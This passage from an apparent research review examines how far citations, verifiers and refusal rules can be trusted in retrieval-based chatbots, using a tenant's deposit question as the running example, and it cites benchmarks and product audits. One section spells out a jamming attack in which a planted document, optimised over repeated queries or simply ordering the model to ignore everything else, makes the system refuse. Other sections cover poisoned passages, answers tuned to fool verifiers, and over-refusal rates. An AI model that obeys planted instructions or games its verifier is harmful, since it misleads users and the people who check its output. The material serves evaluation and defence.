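A careful reader would not cite a bare phrase, because it proves nothing. The abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure applies only to documents with a planted phrase and is weak evidence of how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have taken "Emperor penguin" from a sound passage and then added a needless citation to the altered one. Wallat and colleagues tested only a compressed version of this one model and acknowledge that others might behave differently.

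The direct way to test whether a cited passage influenced the answer is to change the passage and run the question again, as Abbas and colleagues did with false dates. Removing the passage is less reliable. If the statute and an official leaflet both give 21 days, removing the statute will not change the answer, even if the model had relied on it.

How the chatbot arrived at the 21-day figure hardly matters to a tenant who opens the citation and finds the rule there. It does matter to an operator who expects answers to change when the documents do, or who wants to trace a bad answer to its source. It also matters when support is hard to judge. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because a reader of a long judgment or a clinical study may be unable to confirm the claim alone and may trust the citation as a record of how the model reached it.

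### Errors that the writer and the judge share

The chance that an unsupported claim reaches the user is

P(error delivered) = P(claim unsupported) × P(verifier passes it, if unsupported)

A benchmark estimates the last term from errors made by many different models. If the verifier has the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the answer, it will pass a larger share of that model's errors than it did of the benchmark's. For example, a model that misses the condition on the 45-day deadline while writing may well miss it again while checking.

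An automatic checker can share errors with the model whose answers it checks. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced AttrScore, GPT-4 was the best judge on one test set, with about 85% accuracy, but the answers in that set came from a search engine that ran on GPT-4. The researchers caution that this may have biased the result. Shared errors can also come from training. MiniCheck learned from examples that GPT-4 wrote and partly labelled, so it could have GPT-4's blind spots even though it looks independent.

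Using a model from another company has limited benefit because the two models can make the same mistakes. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Astra and Jev both gave the wrong verdict on 66 claims, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent. Both passed 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, compared with an expected six to seven under independence. Blocking a claim when either model rejects it would therefore still let through 12% of the unsupported ones. Some of this overlap probably comes from claims that are hard for any reader, and some from mistaken human labels, which count against both models. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a shared family. To do that, researchers would have to compare how often a verifier passes its own family's errors with how often it passes equally difficult errors from another family.

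### Answers written to pass the check

A verifier's measured error rate also applies only if answers aren't selected for passing its check, but many systems select them this way. CiteGuard-RAG writes a second draft when the first fails. Gao and colleagues found that about half of the gain from choosing the best of four answers disappeared when people judged the answers.

Suppose a verifier passes an unsupported claim with probability q, and the system writes up to n drafts until one passes. If every draft contains a new unsupported claim and the verdicts are independent, the chance that one gets through is

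1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.23, roughly GauntletScore's average miss rate, the chance that an unsupported claim passes at least once is 41% with two drafts and 73% with five. Real drafts are not fully independent, and some retries will fix the error, so the true figures should be lower, but each retry still adds a chance that an unsupported claim passes.

Training a model to satisfy a verifier would apply the same pressure many thousands of times. The model might learn to cite better, or it might learn whatever phrasing the verifier overrates. The conformal guarantee would not protect against overrated phrasing, because the new errors would no longer resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues leave systems optimised against the verifier to future work. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) provides an adversarial test of 624 citations with human-reviewed labels, but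 a fixed set cannot show what a model would learn from training against a particular verifier. An operator can at least use different verifiers for training and for checking answers, and have people judge a sample that neither verifier has selected.

### Using an imperfect verifier

A verifier with known error rates can still save people a lot of work. Suppose a charity has 1,000 claims to check before it publishes a set of answers, and 50 are unsupported. At GauntletScore's RAGTruth rates, the verifier would flag about 190 claims, including 45 of the 50 unsupported ones. Reviewers who read 190 claims chosen at random would find only nine or ten unsupported claims. Three quarters of the flags would be false alarms, but a reviewer can dismiss those. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) similarly accepts automatic evaluators for triage but requires people to judge high-stakes claims against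 a written standard.

This depends on reviewers staying alert, and Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms teach people to ignore the checker. It also depends on having time for review, which a live chatbot lacks because it must answer within seconds. If the chatbot blocked every answer with a flagged claim, and flags were independent of each other, then at the same rates it would block 56% of fully supported five-claim answers.

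A safer way to automate is to act only on a checker's most confident verdicts. When two of GauntletScore's models were both highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only a fifth of claims. Jev's most confident verdicts covered 35% of claims, and 97% of those it passed were supported. The chatbot could deliver such claims at once and send the rest to an adviser. These figures come from benchmarks, so an operator would have to remeasure them on the chatbot's own answers. Goo and colleagues advise against making their system the only safeguard where safety is critical, even after recalibration.

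A trial could show whether a verifier can work unattended. Researchers would take a random sample of answers from a working system, including blocked ones, and have several specialists label every claim after reading the full passages, without seeing the verifier's decisions. They would repeat this with a writing model from the verifier's own family, one from another family, and one trained to pass the check. Individual reviewers would judge the same claims under ordinary time pressure. If the verifier missed no more unsupported claims and rejected no more supported ones than those reviewers did, the case for a human check on every answer would be weak. If it did worse than the reviewers only on answers from the model trained to pass its check, the operator could let it work alone as long as nobody used it to select answers or train the model that writes them.

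## Whether refusal holds up on new questions and under attack

A chatbot that works unattended also has to decide when to refuse, and a refusal rule that works on one set of questions may fail on another. CiteGuard-RAG wrongly refused 1.8% of answerable questions about housing law, but 56% of those about contracts. Researchers have since tested refusal by systematically varying the evidence, and others have found ways to deliberately trigger refusals.

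### Damaging the evidence by degrees

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with 200 questions that leading models could answer from the supplied passages. They then introduced flaws into the questions or the passages, using 176 kinds of alteration in six groups. In the tenant's case, the flaws might look like this:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The passage gives a deadline for "the deposit", but the tenant paid a holding deposit and a security deposit. |
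| Contradiction | One passage gives 21 days and another gives 14. |
| Missing information | No passage contains the deadline. |
| False premise | The tenant asks how to appeal to the deposit court, but the passages say there is no such court. |
| Wrong level of detail | The tenant asks how long landlords in the city take on average, but the passages describe only two cases. |
| Opinion sought from facts | The tenant asks whether 21 days is fair. |

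Each flaw comes in three intensities. At low intensity a careful reader can still answer, so a refusal counts as a false refusal. At medium and high intensity the system should refuse, and an answer counts as a missed refusal. Four language models wrote the altered versions, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. This produced 1,600 test cases with a single source text and 1,506 with ten passages each. An expert checked 180 cases from each set and accepted 93% of the single-text cases and 88% of the ten-passage cases.

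The researchers tested more than 30 models. With a single source text, GPT-4o wrongly refused 62.8% of the answerable questions and missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made. OpenAI's o4-mini had fewer false refusals (17.8%) but missed more of the refusals it should have made (21.5%). The Claude models fell in between, with 32% to 42% false refusals and about 11% missed ones. GPT-4o's 4.3% is doubtful, because the paper also reports that it refused 88.4% of the unanswerable questions, which would leave 11.6% missed. The false refusal rates would probably be lower on ordinary passages, since even the answerable cases contained a slight flaw.

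Good results with one source text did not carry over to ten passages. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with one text, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with ten passages, fifth among the nine leading models. To score on this measure, a model must refuse and also name the right flaw, which matters less to a tenant than whether the chatbot refused at all. Part of the fall also occurred because Claude answered more often. The published averages imply that its score on answerable questions rose from 57.7% to about 67%, although the two tests graded answers differently. Amazon's Nova Premier had a more serious problem, answering 53.7% of the unanswerable questions when it had ten passages.

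Results also depended on the type of flaw. With a single source text, models correctly identified missing information in 76% to 98% of cases, but even the best model recognised the wrong level of detail in only 31%. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on missing information and below 52% on every other flaw. An operator who tested the chatbot only by deleting the deadline from the statute would therefore get too favourable a result.

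Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 extra tokens of reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point. Training had more effect on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model. Training it on pairs of better and worse responses more than tripled its refusal accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning, though from a very low base.

### When the evidence is wrong instead of missing

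Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave models the same questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with different evidence, always five passages per question. In one version, all the passages came from the question's correct sources; in another, two of the five lacked the answer; and in a third, none contained it. In the misleading version, software replaced the answer in one passage with a false one of the same type, such as another person's name, and the other four passages gave no answer.

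Setiawan compared five policies on three small models, averaging the results over models and datasets:

| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with sound passages | Good answers lost when two passages lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Also abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
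| Abstain if the model's memory gives a different answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Abstain if an entailment model finds that a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

The last column covers questions that the model could answer correctly from sound passages. When no passage contained the answer, models explicitly instructed to abstain answered at most 1% of the time. A single misleading passage raised that rate to 14–74%, depending on the model and dataset. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct.

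Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, but the models were arguably following their instruction, which was to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a passage with a false answer can be sufficient. The models also had little else to go on, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly from memory. The two policies that consulted the model's memory caught more falsehoods but also lost many good answers. They also failed when the model's memory and the planted passage contained the same wrong answer.

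The models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and Setiawan limits the conclusions to models of that size. A larger model knows more and might reject more falsehoods about public facts, so the 41.6% may not apply to it. But GPT-5 also followed false medical texts in the tests by Amirshahi and colleagues, so the problem is not confined to small models.

### Why a near miss is harder than an empty result

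If a search returns nothing, ordinary software can send the refusal, so the model cannot guess. If the search returns a passage that is on topic but lacks the answer, such as the leaflet on lodging a deposit, the software passes it to the model.

A near miss can also provide the content for a wrong answer. Suppose the leaflet says that a landlord must lodge the deposit within 30 days. To refuse correctly, the model has to distinguish that duty from the one in the question. If it answers "30 days", simple checks may not catch the mistake, because the cited passage contains that number and most of the answer's other words.

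The evidence on how well models handle near misses is mixed. In Joren and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on only half of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Setiawan also used near misses, the highest-ranked passages that didn't contain the answer, yet much smaller models almost always abstained. Some of the passages that Joren and colleagues counted as insufficient supplied part of a chain of facts, which makes guessing more likely. Setiawan's software also forced every reply to record "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field. Operators can easily copy that field and the explicit instruction. Without the instruction, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the Natural Questions items whose passages lacked the answer.

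### Confidence scores after retrieval

Developers designed most confidence scores for models that see only the question, so these scores may not catch what the instruction misses when a model also sees documents. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested seven such scores on two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. One score roughly counts the different meanings among ten answers to the same question, so a value near 1 means that the answers agree. On PopQA, Mistral averaged 4.18 without documents and 1.08 with a document, whether the document contained the answer or was irrelevant. An operator could not have used this score to tell the two cases apart.

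On PopQA, when the model gave the same answer with the irrelevant document as without it, uncertainty generally stayed level or rose slightly. The fall in uncertainty must therefore come from questions where the document changed the answer. Some of the new answers may have been refusals, which would match one another just as confident errors do. A system that measures agreement between answers should set refusals aside first.

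Soudani and colleagues propose five requirements for an uncertainty measure, assuming that the document is true. Uncertainty should fall when a document supports the model's original answer or corrects a wrong one. It should rise when the model keeps an answer that the document contradicts, or changes a right answer to a wrong one. An irrelevant document that leaves the answer unchanged should have little effect. The measures usually fell when they should have, but they also fell when they should have risen. When retrieval led Llama 2 from a right answer to a wrong one on PopQA, the average number of different meanings among its answers dropped from 2.59 to 1.45, so the model was more consistent after the change.

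Their remedy is to adjust the score according to the evidence:

adjusted uncertainty = (1.20 − α) × uncertainty

α = 0.05 × A + 0.05 × S₀ + 0.90 × S₁

Here A is the agreement between the answers with and without documents, S₀ is the documents' support for the answer without documents, and S₁ is their support for the answer with documents. All three range from 0 to 1, and the verifier MiniCheck computes S₀ and S₁. Suppose the chatbot answers "30 days" without documents but "21 days" when given the statute, which supports only the second answer. Then A = 0, S₀ = 0 and S₁ = 1, so α is 0.90 and the uncertainty is multiplied by 0.30. If the chatbot answers "30 days" both times and the documents don't support it, A = 1 and α is 0.05, so the uncertainty is multiplied by 1.15.

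With the correction, a randomly chosen right answer from Llama 2 on PopQA looked more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time, up from 62%. But the improvement depends on the documents being true. If the chatbot changed its answer to "14 days" after reading the old leaflet, the formula would reduce its uncertainty as much as it did for the statute.

### Documents planted to cause refusals

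An attacker may prefer silence to a false answer. A letting agent who keeps deposits too long might want the chatbot to stop telling tenants about the deadline. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming. Their attacker can edit one document in the collection and question the system repeatedly, but doesn't know which model or retriever it uses. The attack works as follows:

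1. The document begins with the exact question the attacker wants to block, so that the retriever will return it.
2. The rest is a string of 50 tokens. The attacker picks one position, tries 32 random replacements, and asks the system the question with each version in the collection.
3. The attacker keeps the version whose reply most resembles a refusal, then repeats the process at another position.

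The retriever returned these documents more than 97% of the time. Across six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with five passages per question, a single document blocked 28% to 73% of the questions the system had previously answered. The search took 160 rounds on average, which implies about 5,000 questions to the system for each document. Limiting repeated questions would make the search much harder. A cruder document that ordered the model to ignore everything else and refuse sometimes worked better, blocking up to 90%, but it depends on the model obeying instructions in its passages.

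Documents optimised against a small model blocked at most 13% of questions on larger and commercial ones. Documents that Shafran and colleagues optimised directly against commercial models blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate, and all these models are now old. Llama 2 7B was the easiest of three comparable models to jam, although a trustworthiness benchmark ranked it highest. A model trained to decline risky requests may be easier to push into declining others, but three models are weak evidence, and the rankings on other safety benchmarks didn't match how easily the models were jammed.

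The optimised documents are gibberish, and a perplexity filter separates them well from ordinary text. Rewording the question also cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%, which gives some protection because tenants phrase the same question differently. But rewording by the operator's software can make answers to ordinary questions worse. In tests without an attack, 5% to 14% of questions lost their answer after rewording, while a similar share gained one.

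Readable documents are harder to filter. GPT-4 wrote one claiming that the ownership of a Las Vegas hotel was complex and often undisclosed. Such documents prevented answers to between 1% and 53% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. A page saying that deposit deadlines vary and no reliable figure is available could look like honest caution.

Retrieving more passages gave uneven protection. With ten passages instead of three, the attack success rate fell from 72% to 26% on the open model Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B. The attack in *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), which deliberately triggers safety refusals, succeeded more often as the number of passages rose. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) covers attacks that produce vague, non-committal answers, which an operator who counts only refusals would miss.

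A tenant can check a false deadline against the statute, but the reply "I could not find this in our documents" gives them nothing to check and no reason to suspect an attack. The operator can look for jamming by regularly running questions that the documents are known to answer. If one starts to fail, the logged passages will include the document that caused it.

### Harmless questions and harmful passages

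Safety refusals can also happen by accident. If a tenant asks how landlords check references, the retriever might return a forum post on forging payslips alongside ordinary advice. The model may then refuse to answer a harmless question because of the post.

In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave models 263 harmless questions with various mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused only 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law. Most of the mixtures contained harmful text, so Llama's 53.4% is weak evidence of how often it would refuse in ordinary use. The gap between the two models still matters to an operator choosing between them.

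Maskey and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by changing the model's internal states. They averaged these states separately over harmless questions that the model answered and harmless questions that it refused, then added a multiple of the difference while the model wrote each reply. Refusals of harmless questions fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. But the researchers tuned the method on part of the test set, and they did not report how often the adjusted models still refused harmful questions, so a method that suppressed every refusal would have scored just as well.

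### What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose tenants ask the chatbot 1,000 questions, and the documents don't contain the answers to 200 of them. With a strict threshold, the chatbot wrongly refuses 30% of the answerable questions and answers 5% of the unanswerable ones. With a lenient threshold, it wrongly refuses 5% of the answerable questions and answers 25% of the unanswerable ones. These rates are invented, and for simplicity every answer to an answerable question is right and every answer to an unanswerable one is wrong.

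| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 560 | 760 |
| False refusals | 240 | 40 |
| Correct refusals | 190 | 150 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 50 |

Selective accuracy is higher with the strict threshold, at 98% compared with 94%, but it doesn't measure false refusals, and the strict threshold wrongly turned away 200 more tenants. Suppose a false refusal does 1 unit of harm, because the tenant has to wait to see an adviser, and a wrong answer does w units. The total harm is then 240 + 10w with the strict threshold and 40 + 50w with the lenient one, and the two are equal at w = 5. At w = 3, the lenient threshold does less harm, at 190 units compared with 270. At w = 10, the strict one does less, at 340 compared with 540. The strict threshold also sends 430 tenants to advisers instead of 190, and a small charity may not have enough advisers to see them.

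The best threshold also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If that share is u and the error rates stay the same, the costs are equal when

w = 1.25 × (1 − u) / u

When u = 5%, the strict threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about 24 times as harmful as a false refusal. When u = 50%, a wrong answer needs to be only 1.25 times as harmful. A threshold that suits a well-stocked collection can therefore be wrong for a sparse one, even if the model behaves the same way on both.

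The RefusalBench rates allow the same comparison between real models. If 200 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, GPT-4o would make about 502 false refusals and give 9 wrong answers, while o4-mini would make about 142 false refusals and give 43 wrong answers. GPT-4o would be the better choice only if a wrong answer were more than about 10 times as harmful as a false refusal, or 18 times if GPT-4o's missed refusal rate is really 11.6%.

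### Resetting the threshold for each setting

Defenders of abstention can reply that one threshold shouldn't be expected to work everywhere, and that an operator can label local questions and choose a new one, with a conformal guarantee if needed. Soudani and colleagues fitted their correction with only 300 labelled questions per dataset, and the same weights worked best on all three datasets. The RefusalBench results also give this reply some support, because models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more false ones. Much of the difference between models may therefore be in how cautious they are, which a threshold can adjust.

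Labelling 300 questions takes a lot of work, because somebody has to read the documents and decide whether they contain an answer to each one. The operator also has to repeat the work whenever conditions change. Even then, if 60 of the 300 questions are unanswerable and the chatbot answers six of them, its true missed refusal rate could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

Resetting the threshold helps only if the score separates good answers from bad ones. A misleading passage can score as high for sufficiency as a true one, so no sufficiency threshold will remove the answers based on it without also removing many sound ones. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover a blocking document planted after calibration, because the labelled questions used for calibration don't represent it.

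Settling the dispute requires knowing how much of the loss in a new setting comes from the threshold and how much from the score. Researchers could measure this by setting a current system's threshold on one collection and testing it on several others, such as contracts, medical leaflets and a company handbook. On each, they would compare the old threshold, a threshold reset with 300 local labels, and the best possible threshold when every question is labelled. The questions would include near misses, misleading passages and undamaged evidence, and the researchers would add blocking documents only after resetting the threshold.

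If the reset threshold performed nearly as well as the best possible one, at an acceptable total cost, the defenders would be right that poor transfer is mainly a local calibration problem. If the system still refused half the answerable questions or answered most of the misleading ones at the best threshold, the operator would need a better score or more trustworthy documents. If refusals jumped after the blocking documents arrived, the operator would need to control who can add documents, because lowering the threshold to restore the blocked answers would also let more wrong ones through.

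## What audits and incidents show about products in use

Companies that sell retrieval-augmented products seldom publish their thresholds or describe their checks in detail. Outsiders can still test the retriever, the model and every guardrail together by asking the finished product questions and grading its answers.

Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four generative search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Their human raters found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall) and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision). NeevaAI has since closed and the other three engines have changed their models, so the study is now useful mainly as a baseline.

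### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested it alongside two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their 202 questions before the test, so they could not pick ones the products had failed, and graded the answers by hand.

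An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as accurate if it was correct and cited valid authority for its key points, and as incomplete if it refused or left those points uncited. A real case from the wrong jurisdiction did not count as support, even if it contained the rule in question.

| Product and test dates | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
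|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, March–April 2024 | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, May 2024 | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI, March–April 2024 | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, so retrieval probably helped. A single error rate can mislead, as the last column, calculated from the others, shows. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI across all questions, but it gave complete answers to just over a third of them, and nearly half of those answers were hallucinated. It searches only a curated collection of articles by the company's own lawyers, without the cases and statutes themselves. It refused many questions, and the answers it did give were still unreliable.

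Many of the errors involved real citations. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision on repaying fraudulent loans for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching vehicles as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. When the researchers asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real opinion by someone else. These citations are free of hallucination only in the sense that they link to real documents, so a check that the cited documents exist would accept them all.

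One guardrail may even have made errors harder to find. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and its tool sometimes stated a rule from such a case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model writes its answer and leaves out flagged cases. If so, the software keeps the claim but removes the evidence that it is out of date. The tenant's chatbot would do the same if it answered "14 days" and hid the link to the withdrawn leaflet.

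Only 22 of the 202 test questions were trick questions containing a false premise, and the products were most accurate on those. They made many errors on general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Grading was a little uncertain, since a second grader agreed with the first on 85% of a sample of 48 answers, but that is unlikely to explain why Westlaw's tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Lexis+ AI. The figures describe the tools of spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the test.

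### Medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues tested medical citations with an automatic pipeline called SourceCheckup (*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, 2025). They put 800 common medical questions to seven models, split the answers into statements and compared each statement with the sources cited for it, about 58,000 pairs in all. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

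SourceCheckup defines errors differently from the legal study. An unsupported medical statement may be true, and SourceCheckup does not test whether it is. Another model made most of the judgements, so the rates also depend on how strictly that model judged.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it suits the reader's situation. A guideline on adult doses may fully support a sentence about a drug and still be dangerous to a parent who asked about a child. The tenant faces a milder version of this problem if the chatbot accurately cites the deposit law of a neighbouring region.

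### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers for inaccuracy, poor sourcing, missing context, opinion presented as fact, and comment the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting.

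| Assistant | At least one significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Many of the other answers counted in the 45% had missing sources or sources that did not support their claims. Gemini accounts for much of the total, since the other three assistants average 34% in the first column and 18% in the second.

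One Gemini answer combined several faults. A journalist at Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news, altered the quotation, and linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. A citation check would have caught the wrong link, but the answer might have passed with the right one, because the segment did contain most of the quoted words.

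The design may have inflated some of these rates. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do, and journalists graded how the assistants treated their own employers' work. But *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) describes a repeat of the test by a Polish research organisation, which got similar results. The BBC's part of the study also shows signs of progress, as 37% of answers had a significant problem, compared with 51% in its earlier test.

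The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including the extra questions that some broadcasters added. The refusal rate in the first BBC study was 3%. These products abstained too rarely, perhaps because their developers expect users to dislike refusals, whereas the laboratory tests of refusal found models that abstained far too often.

An assistant asked for links may return unusable ones. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven assistants every day for a month for the five main news events in Quebec and the address of an article about each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, he collected 839 addresses, of which 311 led to an article. The assistant had described the article accurately in 142 of those cases, or 17% of all the addresses. Only one person graded the answers, and the request was demanding, but a program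 could have detected most of the failures by trying to open each link before delivering the answer.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers for factual accuracy, timeliness, consistency and two other criteria. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the sensitive civic topics. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. Some answers also changed from day to day, which asking each question only once could not have revealed.

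ChatEurope (2026), a news service run by European media partners, has a chatbot that answers only from the service's own collection of articles and links every answer to its sources. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team reports that the chatbot works as long as the articles contain the answer, but many users wanted advice on their own situation, which news articles can't give. Vague questions tended to bring up articles from the wrong period. The team also replaced its first model, the fastest available, because its answers left out details from the articles. The report is the team's own and gives no error rate, so it is better evidence of what problems occur than of how often they do.

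### AI search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are short generated summaries that appear with search results. At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi measured how accurate the summaries were and, separately, whether their sources supported them. Its software ran Google searches using the questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Oumi ran the test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and again in early 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. GPT-5 compared each summary with the reference answer, and Oumi's verifier checked every claim against the extracts that Google linked to.

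| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The Gemini 2 figures and the 56% come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the 54% is calculated from the two figures above it. The summaries became both more accurate and harder to verify. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in laboratory tests of Gemini models. A model that has learned more in training can give more correct answers that its sources don't contain.

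"Correct" applies only to the question asked. A summary that gives the right year for a treaty but adds two false details about the signing still counts as correct. "Fully supported" is much stricter, because one unsupported claim fails the whole summary. If each claim had an independent 80% chance of support, a summary of two claims would be fully supported 64% of the time, and one of four claims only 41%. Longer summaries could therefore explain some of the fall between the two Gemini versions. Counting individual claims avoids this problem, and by that measure the sources supported 67% of claims in the Gemini 3 summaries.

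Oumi's method may also overstate the lack of support. Oumi assumed that Gemini's input was limited to the linked extracts and their page titles and addresses. If the evidence was elsewhere on the same page, the verifier would have counted the claim as unsupported, even though a reader could have confirmed it by scrolling down. The company left out summaries whose links did not point to specific extracts, checked its verifier by hand on only a small sample, and sells tools for building such verifiers. The comparison between the two Gemini versions is probably more reliable than either absolute figure, because Oumi used the same verifier for both.

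Google objects that people don't search for the kinds of questions in SimpleQA, and that some of the reference answers are wrong. It prefers a smaller set that its own researchers have verified. Oumi replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other. This answers the objection about wrong reference answers but not the one about the choice of questions, since the verified set is drawn from the original.

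### What a test from outside cannot measure

LexisNexis says that each question to Lexis+ AI goes through at least five checkpoints. Magesh and colleagues could see when an answer was wrong, but not which checkpoint had failed to catch the error or whether the retriever had missed the right case. Auditors never see the drafts that a guardrail blocks, so they can estimate how often errors reach users but can't separate the verifier's miss rate from the model's error rate. They also can't tell whether a refusal means that the collection lacked the answer or that a strict verifier rejected a good draft.

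To measure what a guardrail contributes, the company would have to run the same questions with it on and off and let outsiders grade both sets of answers. Even ordinary access can be hard to get. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and granted access only after the researchers published their first results.

The choice of questions can change a result as much as the choice of product. In the EBU study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. For the same assistants in the same weeks, an auditor who asked only the first kind of question would have reported a rate about one-fifth as high as an auditor who asked only the second. Neither kind of question would measure how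 often the housing charity's chatbot gives a wrong deadline.

The definition of an error matters just as much. Oumi's one test of Gemini 3 could produce the headline "9% wrong" or "61% not trustworthy". The legal study's 17% and the EBU's 45% can't be used to rank products against each other, because the first counts false statements and false citations, while the second also counts missing context and editorial tone. The audits show that the failures found in the laboratory also occur in products people pay for, but not whether a laboratory rate of, say, 10% would become 5% or 20% after release.

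### The groundedness filters that cloud providers sell

Operators who don't want to build a verifier can pay to use one from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three offer filters that compare an answer with its source text, and the scores described in their documentation differ.

Amazon's filter in Bedrock Guardrails scores each answer separately for grounding and relevance. The documentation gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Japan when the source names the capitals of Japan and the United Kingdom. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" is ungrounded, while "The capital of the UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and the service blocks any answer that falls below either threshold. Amazon suggests a high threshold where tolerance for error is low, as in finance, but warns that a high threshold blocks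 more answers.

Google's version returns a support score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of an answer's claims that the source text supports. It also attaches citations to individual claims whose support meets a separate threshold, 0.6 by default. Microsoft's filter reports whether an answer contains ungrounded text, how much of the answer is ungrounded, and where that text is. It can also suggest a correction.

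An answer can pass on its overall support score even when its most important claim is unsupported. Suppose the chatbot makes four correct claims from the statute about inspections and receipts, then adds an unsupported fifth, "You will get your deposit back within 30 days". The support score would be about 4/5 = 0.80, which would pass a threshold of 0.75. An operator who cares about deadlines should therefore check each claim and block any answer whose deadline lacks support.

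The thresholds aren't interchangeable either. A score of 0.8 from Google is an estimate that 80% of the claims in an answer are grounded, while 0.8 from Amazon is a confidence that the answer is grounded, so an operator who changes provider has to use labelled answers to choose a new threshold. Like other verifiers, the three filters don't check whether the source text itself is accurate.

### A refund policy at Air Canada

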